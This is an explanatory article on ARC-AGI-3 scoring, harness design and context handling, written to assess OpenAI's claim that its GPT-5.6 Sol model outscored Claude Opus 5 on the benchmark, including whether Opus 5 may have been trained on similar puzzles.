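# OpenAI's July 2026 claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3

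## What ARC-AGI-3 tests and how it is scored

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small puzzle games. Five days earlier, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, had published a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a results page titled *Claude Opus 5*. The AI news site The Decoder compared the two scores and reported that Sol had beaten Opus 5.

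Different organisations produced the two scores, using different games and different software between the model and the game. How much these differences matter depends on how the benchmark works.

François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation in April 2024. Donations fund it, including some from AI labs. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, donors get no privileged access to the unpublished games and no influence over what ARC Prize tests or when it publishes. Its benchmarks are all called ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first two versions, the model saw a puzzle and returned a finished grid as its answer. In March 2026 ARC Prize launched the third version, which replaced the puzzles with games. The leading models could barely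 play them. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a program that helps models explore unfamiliar environments, lists scores of 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came out in July 2026. The three GPT-5.6 models are Sol, Terra and Luna.

### The games

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. It is turn-based, so the player acts and then sees the result. ARC Prize's *Actions*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, lists the controls: four actions that roughly mean up, down, left and right, a fifth whose effect varies (interact, rotate, attach and so on), a sixth that clicks on a chosen cell, and an undo. Each game uses some of these actions and shows the player which ones are available, but not which cells respond to a click.

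The player knows little else at the start. No text explains the rules or what counts as winning. In its prompt, ARC Prize tells AI models that this is a game, that the goal is to win, and how to submit an action. The player has to try actions, watch what changes, work out what the goal might be and plan how to reach it. The games also avoid language and factual knowledge, so having read a great deal should not help much.

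One of the games that anyone can play is tu93. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 analysis of a later OpenAI model, describes it as a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. Players aren't told which coloured shapes are the guards or what happens when one gets close, so they have to find out by moving.

Every game has several levels, and the player must finish one to reach the next. The 25 games that ARC Prize has published have six to ten levels each, and *Schema* counts 183 in total. The early levels are easy and work as a tutorial, while the later ones combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. A player who gets stuck can restart the current level. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a reset counts as an action and never takes the player back to a completed level.

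People and models get the same information, but a person sees it as a coloured picture, while a model in the tests at issue here reads it as text, with one symbol per cell.

### Harness, context and reasoning

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs a separate program, called a harness, to play the game. The harness sends the model the current grid, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and determines how much of the model's history is included in its input.

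The dispute centres on this control over the past, because a language model does not automatically carry information over from one request to the next. Developers use commercial models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. For each request, the model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. ARC-AGI-3 fills that window quickly. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, a record with one full grid for each of 300 moves runs to more than 1.2 million characters. The harness eventually has to drop or condense part of the record.

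Models such as Sol also write private reasoning before the visible reply, and the API does not normally show it to the developer. If a model works out on turn 12 that the red block is a key, it may record this only in its private reasoning. Whether the model still has that information on turn 13 depends on the harness and the API settings. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward a model's visible replies. OpenAI's 38.3% comes from a harness with two further settings. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning available on later turns, and compaction replaces a long conversation with a condensed version so that the model can continue.

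Another setting, reasoning effort, controls how much a model thinks before it answers. The programmer Simon Willison lists the levels for GPT-5.6 as none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Higher effort usually produces more text and costs more per answer. The same model can have several scores on one benchmark because it can be run at different effort levels.

### Public, Semi-Private and fully private games

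ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play or download the 25 games in the public set and test a program on them. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 unpublished.

ARC Prize uses 55 of the unpublished games, the Semi-Private set, to test commercial models for its official ranking. Testing a commercial model means sending the games to the company that runs it, so they could leak. ARC Prize therefore requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but accepts that limited leakage may occur over time. The remaining 55 games form the fully private set, which ARC Prize reserves for its prize competition and makes available to only a very small number of trusted parties. Outside researchers generally cannot use either set, so papers such as *Schema* report their own results on the 25 public games.

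When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it ruled that the official ranking would never include public-set scores, because of the risk of overfitting, which here means doing well on particular games because somebody prepared for them. A developer can study the public set for weeks, and nobody can check afterwards how much of that knowledge went into the system. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a program that cannot learn new games but scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

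OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is from the public set, while the 30.2% for Opus 5 is from the Semi-Private set. Sol's score could not have entered the official ranking, however high it was. It lacks the protection against advance preparation that unpublished games provide, though this is not evidence that OpenAI prepared Sol for the public games. The score is also not "verified", ARC Prize's term for a result it obtained itself under its testing policy.

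ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. At launch, it said the public games were intentionally easier than the unpublished ones for both humans and AI. In its *Official Testing Policy*, it now says the public games are harder than the Semi-Private ones and that it expects Semi-Private scores to be higher. The policy does not give a reason for the change.

### The human baseline

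ARC-AGI-3 scores are measured against human performance. ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that they received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved, and that the organisers did not mention AI. Participants had one attempt at each game and had never seen it before. *VISTA* (2026), a paper that uses the same human data, reports a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. It also reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize gives 458 for the dataset it released.

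Around ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

Each level has its own human baseline, which is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls this the "upper median" and gives the example that with either four or five finishers, the baseline is the third-lowest count. Elsewhere, ARC Prize calls the same baseline the "median" and leaves out the rule for even numbers.

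Older descriptions of the benchmark define the human baseline more strictly. Until 14 April 2026, it was the second-best human performance on each level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize had noticed that in at least one level, an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one very efficient run penalized everyone who guessed wrong. Switching to the median, together with a change to the maximum score per level, raised scores by about half a percentage point. Both July results came after this change, so the old definition explains none of the gap between them.

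The baseline for a level counts only the people who completed it. In the public game sp80, only two of the twelve players finished all six levels. Going by those replays, the baseline for the last level is the slower of those two players. The median finisher may be an ordinary player on an easy level, but on a hard level even the slowest finisher has outperformed most of the group.

A typical person would score well below 100%. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each game, not that any one person could finish them all. OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but the completion rates also suggest an average far below 100%. In the game sp80, for example, ten of the twelve players earned no points for at least the final level.

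### From actions to a percentage

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It combines how far a player gets with how few actions the player needs. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model's reasoning between moves doesn't add to the count, however long it is.

The calculation starts with a single level. Let h be the human baseline for that level and a the number of actions the AI took to complete it:

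level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model scores 1 on a level if it matches the baseline and 0 if it never completes the level. The maximum keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the score for a game. If people need 20 actions and a model finds a trick that takes 2, the model would score 100 on that level without a maximum, compared with 1 for matching the baseline.

ARC Prize has written this formula in different ways. One version caps the ratio h / a at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of about 1.32. The current documentation squares the ratio first and then caps the level score at 1.15. *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper on another program for playing these games, also squares first and describes this as the official scorecards' method, so this is the version to rely on. The two versions differ only on levels where the AI used fewer actions than the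 baseline. With a baseline of 20 actions and a solution in 18, the level scores 1.15 under the current rule and about 1.23 under the other.

The next step is to combine the levels of a game. Each level has a weight equal to its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. For a game with n levels, where the AI completes the first k and s₁, s₂ and so on are the level scores:

game score = (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n), up to a maximum of (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

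Each game's score is capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a model can't make up for unsolved levels by being very fast on the easy ones. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games, so a game with six levels counts as much as a game with ten.

Imagine a game with five levels, of which the AI completes three:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
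|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is (1 + 0.5 + 3) / 15 = 30%. The maximum for completing three levels is (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%, which the AI would have reached if it had solved level 2 in 20 actions. Solving the first three levels even faster would not have raised the score further, but completing level 4 at the human pace would have added almost 27 percentage points.

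The weights make early levels count for little. In a public game with six levels, the first level contributes at most 1/21 of the game's score, or 4.8%. In the one public game with ten levels, it contributes at most 1.8%. A model that completes the tutorial in every game and then gets stuck will score close to zero.

Squaring similarly reduces the credit for slow solutions. If the score were simply h / a, a model that took twice as many actions as the baseline would get half the credit for a level. ARC Prize thought this too generous because it would barely separate a model that plays almost like a human from one that tries things until something works. With squaring, a model gets 25% for taking twice as many actions, 11% for three times as many and 1% for ten times as many. An AI that finishes all five levels in the example but takes twice the human number of actions on each scores 25%,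 which is less than the 30% scored by the AI that never got past level 3.

Very different play can therefore produce the same percentage. A score of 30% might come from a model that finishes every level at about 1.8 times the human action count, or from one that plays perfectly in three games out of ten and fails completely in the rest. The strongest models seem closer to the second pattern. ARC Prize observed in September 2026 that these models generally play within the range of human efficiency once they understand how a game works. If this also holds for Sol and Opus 5, they lost points mostly on levels they did not solve.

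An AI can score 100% without matching the median human's efficiency on every level, because a level score can go up to 1.15 and good levels can make up for a weaker one. ARC Prize's description of 100% as beating every level at or above that efficiency is therefore slightly stricter than the actual scoring. In the five-level game, an AI that uses at least 7% fewer actions than the baseline on levels 1 to 4 can take 47 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 40, and still get 100%.

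ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human action count on a level, because running a leading model on the full benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars. On level 4 of the example, the limit would be 150 actions. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible, since a solution at exactly that point would earn only 4% of the level's value. That is right about the level itself, but a model that is stopped there also can't play the later levels, which carry the most weight. A model that would have worked out the game after 160 actions therefore gets no score for those later levels.

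## ARC Prize's test of GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8%

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's table of scores, has an entry with the same date that lists Sol at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3's Semi-Private games at max effort. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), lists the same score for Sol, along with 0.8% for Terra and 0.18% for Luna, the two smaller models. The announcement does not mention the harness.

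Sol's 7.78% was a record by a wide margin. The best score when the benchmark launched in March was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, then scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, about a fifth of Sol's score. The only published result for Opus 4.8 is from a run at high effort, so it might have done better at max effort.

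The Semi-Private set has 55 games, so each is worth at most 1.8 percentage points. A model would get 7.78% by finishing a little over four games at human pace and scoring zero on the others. It would get 0.43%, as GPT-5.5 did, by completing only the first level of five games, if each of those games had six levels.

Sol was also the first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, to complete a whole game in a verified test, as the newsletter writer Alberto points out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Before the launch, a team at Duke University and the company Symbolica AI had each built a harness with which AI models solved all three games then public, but those results were not verified.

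OpenAI reported that Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the same harness, equivalent to a little over three complete games. This is higher than Sol's Semi-Private score, even though ARC Prize's current policy describes the public games as the harder set.

Alberto reports that the evaluation at max effort cost close to $20,000, or about $360 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, which for Sol were $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes.) The total was about twice the $10,000 maximum per run in ARC Prize's testing policy, which the foundation exceeded again when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September.

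ARC Prize runs each test only once, so luck plays some part in the score. Completing one more or one fewer game would have changed Sol's score by up to 1.8 points, which is too little to put its lead over the older models in doubt.

### One turn in the Standard harness

ARC Prize obtained the 7.78% with its Standard harness. In the launch paper it wrote that official scores would use no harness at all, by which it meant no program designed for these games. Some program still has to pass text back and forth, and a turn goes roughly like this:

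1. The harness sends the model ARC Prize's instructions, the conversation so far, and the newest frame (the current state of the grid) as text, along with the level the model is on.
2. The model reasons in private and then writes a visible reply. ARC Prize gives it no tools, so it can't run code or save a file.
3. The harness looks for an action in the reply. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains that the reply can be ordinary text containing the name of an available action, or a structured command. If a structured command is invalid, the harness asks again.
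4. The game carries out the action and returns a new frame, or several frames if something moves across the screen.
5. The harness adds the visible reply and the new frame to the conversation. It discards the private reasoning.
6. Once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages. This is called rolling truncation.

The last two steps are the ones that OpenAI later blamed for much of Sol's low score.

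ARC Prize gives the model five sentences of instructions. In the fourth, it explains that the harness will execute the final action in the reply. The fifth is "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The model can therefore write at any length before it names its move, and can use that space for notes to itself.

Alberto quotes an example from ARC Prize's analysis, a reply by Sol in the game lp85. Sol wrote that the horizontal tracks were independent of each other, planned to park one tile a step to the right so that a vertical loop could move another tile without disturbing the first, and ended with a click on cell 48, 37. Sol could read all of this again on the next turn. If it had replied with only the click, the harness would have kept the move but not the reason for it.

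A model can store a lot of information in its notes. GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months after Sol, used them to record object positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In ARC Prize's example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

But a model can save only what it writes in its reply, and it has to choose what to write before it's clear what will matter. Suppose it considers three explanations for a moving block, rejects two in its private reasoning and replies with "ACTION3". On the next turn it can see that it moved left, but not what the three explanations were or which two it rejected. The instructions state that the reply will carry over, but not that the private reasoning won't.

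They don't mention rolling truncation either. The harness eventually drops older messages, including the model's notes. ARC Prize says the Standard harness lets a model carry notes forward throughout a game, but in a long game this is true only if the model keeps copying its important notes into newer replies.

### When the oldest moves disappear

A full frame has 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, 175,000 characters are enough for 42 frames, even with a line break after each row, which brings a frame to 4,160 characters.

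The exact number of frames depends on the text format. OpenAI says grids make up the vast majority of the text and that its models read them at one token per character. This is consistent with a compact format, but there could also be spaces or commas between the cells. A separator after every cell would roughly double the length of a frame and leave room for only 21 frames.

The model's replies also take up space. If Sol wrote 500 characters per turn, the compact format would leave room for about 37 turns. The model probably starts to lose its earliest moves after about 40 turns, and sooner if it writes long notes or the game has many animations, since one action can then return several frames.

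Forty turns are enough for most opening levels. In the public game vc33, people finish the first level in fewer than five actions. The sixth level takes them about 50, so even a model that matched that count would lose sight of the start of the level before finishing it. ARC Prize stops a model after 250 actions on that level, and a model near that limit would see only about the last sixth of its attempt. Truncation therefore hurts models mainly in the later levels, which also carry the most weight in the score.

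A model that has lost its old moves still sees the current frame, and it may be able to tell from the last 40 turns how the controls work. It loses anything that it saw once, early on, and did not write down again, such as what happened when it touched a certain block in level 2 or which approach to the current level it has already tried.

ARC Prize knew about the problem before the launch. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls context management a central challenge of the benchmark and says that simply keeping a rolling window of frames quickly uses up a model's context. The Duke team's harness got around this by letting the model write Python code to search the record of its past actions.

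ARC Prize kept its harness plain because it wanted to measure the model, and it worried that people who build a harness put their own knowledge of the games into it. It had some evidence for this. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with ARC Prize's plain harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In bp35, which the Duke researchers had not had access to, the model scored 0.0% with both.

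That is a good argument against giving official scores to harnesses tuned on a few of the games, but a weaker one for discarding a model's reasoning, because keeping the reasoning adds no human knowledge of any game. The tr87 result also shows how much a score of zero can depend on the harness, since the same model that scored zero in the plain setup played the game almost perfectly with a different harness.

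### The study of 160 replays

In May 2026, two months before Sol came out, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how models lose, using 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the Semi-Private games.

The staff downloaded the logs and wrote down a winning strategy for each game. They then had the AI coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and look for mistakes, first in single games and then across games and models. A human checked the findings.

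The two models' replays are not quite comparable. GPT-5.5 returned no readable reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" that made it describe more explicitly how it interpreted the game and what it planned to try next. If those descriptions were part of its visible replies, the harness carried them forward, and GPT-5.5 may have had more earlier context in the replays than in the run that produced its official score.

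The most common failure was that a model identified what an action did but never worked out how to use it to complete the game. In the game cd82, the player must rotate a container correctly and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that rotated the container by its fourth step and the one that applied paint by its sixth. It never worked out how to combine the two actions and scored 0%.

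Truncation can't be the cause, since nothing had dropped out of the conversation after six steps. ARC Prize could read Opus's private reasoning and reports that Opus never saw the connection, rather than seeing it and then losing it. Memory could still have mattered indirectly, because a model that starts over on every turn can't build on its earlier thoughts and has to make the whole inference in one turn.

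In other games, the models mistook the game for one they knew from their training data. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, which is about combining keys, was Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. It wasted its actions testing that idea and also scored 0%. Forgetting doesn't explain why a model would think of Breakout in the first place.

It could explain why a model returns to such ideas after the game has given it reason to drop them. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images of each other, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. A player that can't remember ruling out Tetris might well do this, but so might one that remembers and can't decide.

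The third failure was completing a level without understanding it. On the first level of ka59, Opus 4.7 worked from the false theory that a click teleported the active character, but the level was forgiving and it finished in 37 actions. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus kept its theory, inferred that it had to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered.

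Opus's problem here was that it held on to a mistake, which a better memory would also have preserved. Its run in ar25 looks more like forgetting. Opus understood the mirrored movement by step 4 and finished the first level. At step 227, in the second level, it discovered that the mirror axis could be moved, which was the new idea it needed. It then turned to rules that didn't exist, about punching holes and needing a flip. At about 40 turns per window, the frames showing the axis move would have been gone by around step 270, and the discovery with them unless Opus had kept it in its notes.

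Lost memory is therefore a plausible cause of only some of these failures. It also doesn't account for the difference between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, but rarely committed to any of them. If forgetting had been the main problem for both, their mistakes would probably have been more alike.

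Sol failed later in the process than either of them. In the passages from ARC Prize's analysis that Alberto quotes, Sol almost always worked out the main mechanics of a game, but lost when the solution required more steps than it could turn into a working plan. The Standard harness is most likely to hurt Sol on these longer solutions because it discards Sol's reasoning after each move, so Sol can only keep a fifteen-move plan by writing it down.

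Alberto drew a similar conclusion soon after the launch. He thought Sol was already intelligent enough to reach 50% but needed better software around it to help it remember its plans. But a model that is bad at long plans would fail at the same point. Telling these two explanations apart required running Sol again with its memory intact, which OpenAI did later that month.

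## ARC Prize's test of Claude Opus 5: 30.2%

Sol held the record for 15 days. On 24 July 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, ARC Prize reported that the model had scored 30.16% on the Semi-Private games at high effort. The previous Opus model, Opus 4.8, had scored 1.52%, a result ARC Prize announced on 1 June. The Opus score therefore rose about twentyfold in less than two months.

Anthropic gives two different figures for the lead. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the launch announcement, puts the score at three times that of the next-best model. The *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, puts it at roughly four times the previous best on the official leaderboard. Opus 5's 30.2% is 3.9 times Sol's 7.78%.

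ARC Prize did not run Opus 5 at max effort because the testing window was too short. Sol's score came from a run at max effort, so the difference in settings, if it mattered, probably put Opus 5 at a disadvantage. On ARC-AGI-2, going from high to max effort raised Opus 5's score from 88.3% to 90.4%, but that is weak evidence about ARC-AGI-3, where the model had far more room to improve.

ARC Prize's write-up doesn't give the cost of the Opus 5 run. The test of Opus 4.8 cost about $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread on X. Both models have the same token prices, but the cost also depends on how many turns a model plays and how much it writes on each turn.

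Anthropic sells a more expensive model, Claude Fable 5, which it considers more capable overall than Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize put "Fable-class" models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. That figure can't have been on the official leaderboard, since Anthropic gives Sol's 7.78% as the best earlier score there. It may come from the public games, in which case comparing it with Opus 5's 30.2% has the same problem as comparing Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's score.

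### The missing public-set score

The natural comparison for OpenAI's 38.3% would be Opus 5's score on the same 25 public games, but neither ARC Prize's write-up nor Anthropic's two documents report that score.

ARC Prize reported that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had finished before. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 played four of the five at or above human level, and the number of public games finished by at least one model rose to six. Each public game is worth 4 percentage points, so four games at human level give a rough minimum of 16% for the missing public score. The fifth game and any levels Opus 5 completed in other games would add to that.

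Opus 5's score on the public games could be much higher than 30.2%. Sol and Opus 4.8 both did better on the public games than on the Semi-Private ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, in OpenAI's run with the Standard harness, and 7.78% on the Semi-Private games, while Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and about 1.5%. Opus 5 may follow the same pattern, but two models are too few to estimate how much higher its public score would be.

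MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 Benchmarks*, a blog post by a company that sells software for building AI agents, cites a breakdown of the 30.16% in which Opus 5 fully completed about 20% of the Semi-Private games and scored zero on another 20%. The post doesn't name the breakdown's author. If the numbers are right, Opus 5 finished about 11 of the 55 games. If it played those at human pace, they would account for 20 of its 30 points, and the 33 games in between would have averaged about 17% each, slightly more than a model gets for completing the first two levels of a six-level game.

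Opus 5 finished at least five of the 25 public games, which is also 20%, so its completion rates on the two sets were probably similar. A public score of around 30% is therefore plausible, though the partly completed games could make it much higher or lower.

### Reflection equations in ar25

The most detailed account of Opus 5's play is of ar25, the public game in which objects move as mirror images of each other. ARC Prize had a language model review the transcript, and Anthropic summarised the review in its system card. Opus 5 completed all eight levels in 294 actions and scored 100%, whereas Opus 4.7 was still on the second level after 227 actions.

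By the second level, Opus 5 had turned the mirror effect into an equation. MindStudio's *How Claude Opus 5 Cracked ARC-AGI-3 With Algebraic Reasoning* paraphrases it as "four center equals two times axis minus five center", where four and five are presumably the colour codes of the two objects. If the mirror is at position m and a piece is at position x, the mirror image is at:

x′ = 2m − x

Suppose the mirror is at column 20 and the piece is at column 14, which puts the image at column 26. To get the image to a target at column 30, the player can solve the equation for x and move the piece to column 10. If the mirror can move too, the player can instead leave the piece in place and shift the mirror to column 22. In the equation, the position of the movable mirror, which Opus 4.7 had failed to use, is just a second number to adjust.

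By level 8, Opus 5 had extended the equation to two dimensions. It sorted 60 targets into mirrored quadrants and calculated where every piece had to go before moving any. This suits ARC Prize's scoring, which doesn't count calculation as an action.

The review also found weaknesses. On one game level, Opus 5 produced elaborate theories without testing them, then abruptly corrected itself. It also repeated itself a lot, but its failed attempts changed its interpretation of the game, so it didn't get stuck in a loop.

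According to The Decoder, researchers had not previously seen a model translate these games into algebra. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had already noticed the mirrored movement, however, and in June ARC Prize credited Opus 4.8 with finding the reflection rule in ar25. Opus 5 seems to have added an exact formula, which it used through the last level.

ARC Prize attributes the higher score to stronger logical reasoning, which it says allows "more autonomous exploration, planning, and execution across unfamiliar environments". The ar25 run fits this explanation, but it is a single game, and one that Opus 5 won. The explanation also mostly describes better play. It doesn't identify what Anthropic changed between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, or show whether the improvement extends to problems unlike these games.

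### Visible notes as memory

The equations may also have helped Opus 5 retain information between turns. In the Standard harness, an equation that Opus 5 wrote in a visible reply was still there on the next turn, but its private reasoning was not. The mirror formula also fits in about 20 characters, while a single frame needs more than 4,000. A model that has the formula no longer needs the dozens of frames it used to work it out.

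Opus 5 took 294 actions to finish ar25, so rolling truncation would have removed its notes from level 2 long before level 8. Repeating those notes, which the review counted as a weakness, could therefore have helped keep them in the conversation.

This is an inference, as neither ARC Prize nor Anthropic has published a test of how much Opus 5's score depended on its notes. But ARC Prize described the general mechanism in its September analysis of GPT-6 Astra, writing that the Standard harness leaves the model to decide what to preserve in its visible notes. It also reported seeing notes similar to Astra's in other models, which it did not name.

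Models from different companies may also differ in how much they write. ARC Prize said in its June thread that GPT and Gemini models did not write out their reasoning in their replies, and that it had changed its prompt to tell models that their context carries forward. A model loses more between turns when its reasoning is not in its reply. This could have given Claude models an advantage in the Standard harness that has little to do with how well they reason. Sol wrote some useful notes, such as its plan for the tiles in lp85, so the difference may have been small by July.

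Good note-taking can't fully explain Opus 5's score, because Opus 4.8 could also carry its replies forward and scored 1.5%. ARC Prize found that Opus 4.8 understood the games as objects and systems and got through early levels, but then committed to a wrong sub-goal. Writing that sub-goal down would only have made the mistake last longer. If notes made the difference for Opus 5, that was probably because its notes contained better ideas.

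All of this assumes that Anthropic's API did not give Opus 5 access to its earlier private reasoning anyway. The model does better with more support. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 inside a full agent program.

### Was the gain specific to these puzzles?

Anthropic has not explained how Opus 5 improved so much. The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. People could have labelled useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries in such games. Anthropic could then have encouraged exploration and self-correction through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

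Keeping the Semi-Private games secret offers little protection against this. Secrecy makes it hard for a company to train on those 55 games, but anyone can study the 25 public ones and build hundreds more with coloured grids, hidden rules and levels of increasing difficulty. A model trained on these would still have to work out each Semi-Private game, but it would already have learned what kinds of rules to expect and how to find them, which is part of what the benchmark is meant to test.

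The Decoder points out that, unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after the benchmark's format became public. Anthropic could therefore have trained it specifically for the benchmark. But Sol came out only two weeks before Opus 5, so OpenAI had a similar opportunity, at least in the last months of development.

Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides better evidence. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

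In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle or made a very good guess. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern fitted training on genre-specific data, but acknowledged that Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

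Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. He said the conventional puzzle may not test novelty, since its mechanics are familiar, and the low score on the unusual one could be an isolated regression. He noted that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall.

Kamradt is right that one bad game is weak evidence. His objection doesn't explain the smaller gain across Witness as a whole, but ARC Prize's scoring might explain part of it. It gives later levels more weight, so completing three levels of a game at human pace scores six times as high as completing one. Unless Witness uses similar weights, the same improvement in play would produce a smaller gain there.

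Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, though far smaller ones than on ARC-AGI-3. He compared this to coding, where models first mastered fixed exercises such as HumanEval, then moved on to frequently updated competitions, and eventually became today's coding agents. He expects ARC-AGI-3 to receive the most training effort first because it is the best-known target for interactive reasoning. As researchers add more unusual cases, models could learn to handle a wider range of abstract problems.

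The scoring formula doesn't explain why the models rank differently on the two benchmarks. Opus 5 is about ten points ahead of the Fable models on ARC-AGI-3, by ARC Prize's rough figure, but only level with Fable 5 on Witness. MindStudio also reports that Opus 5 is behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. ARC-AGI-3 therefore looks like a particular strength of Opus 5, which could come from practice on similar games. Anthropic describes the training data only as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, so it's unclear whether the data included such games.

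## OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol: 38.3%

OpenAI raised Sol's score without changing the model. In the post of 29 July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI reported running Sol twice on the 25 public games. It scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own.

Sol's low official score had puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well on problems that look harder. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in graph theory. It had also beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and the card game Slay the Spire through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

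Those successes are weak evidence that something was wrong with the test. Pokémon FireRed has many guides online, while the ARC-AGI-3 games are new and come without instructions. The closest match to those games is a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data cutoff. The AI writer Ethan Mollick showed Sol winning the challenge in Codex. But the game's cards have text explaining what they do.

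Bigio and Sanders then looked at some of Sol's attempts, as ARC Prize had done with GPT-5.5, and had the same first impression that the model didn't seem very bright. It took a long time over each move and made little progress. They traced much of this to rolling truncation and the loss of Sol's private reasoning after every move, and replaced both with features of OpenAI's Responses API.

### Retained reasoning

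OpenAI offers developers two main ways to hold a conversation with a model. In the older one, the Chat Completions API, the developer's program stores the conversation and resends all of it with every request. It contains only the visible messages, so the model's private reasoning is lost after each reply. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) compares this to a detective who forgets the clues every time he leaves the room.

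The Responses API can store the reasoning along with the messages. In a game, it works like this:

1. The harness sends the first frame. Sol reasons in private and replies with an action.
2. OpenAI stores the response, including the private reasoning, and gives it an ID.
3. The harness carries out the action. It then sends the new frame together with the ID of the previous response.
4. OpenAI's server uses the ID to put the earlier frames, replies and private reasoning back into Sol's context.
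5. Sol reasons about the new frame with all of this available, and its response gets an ID of its own.

In the earlier example of the moving block, Sol would still have its remaining explanation on the next turn, along with its reasons for rejecting the other two. The developer cannot read this reasoning because the API does not return its text.

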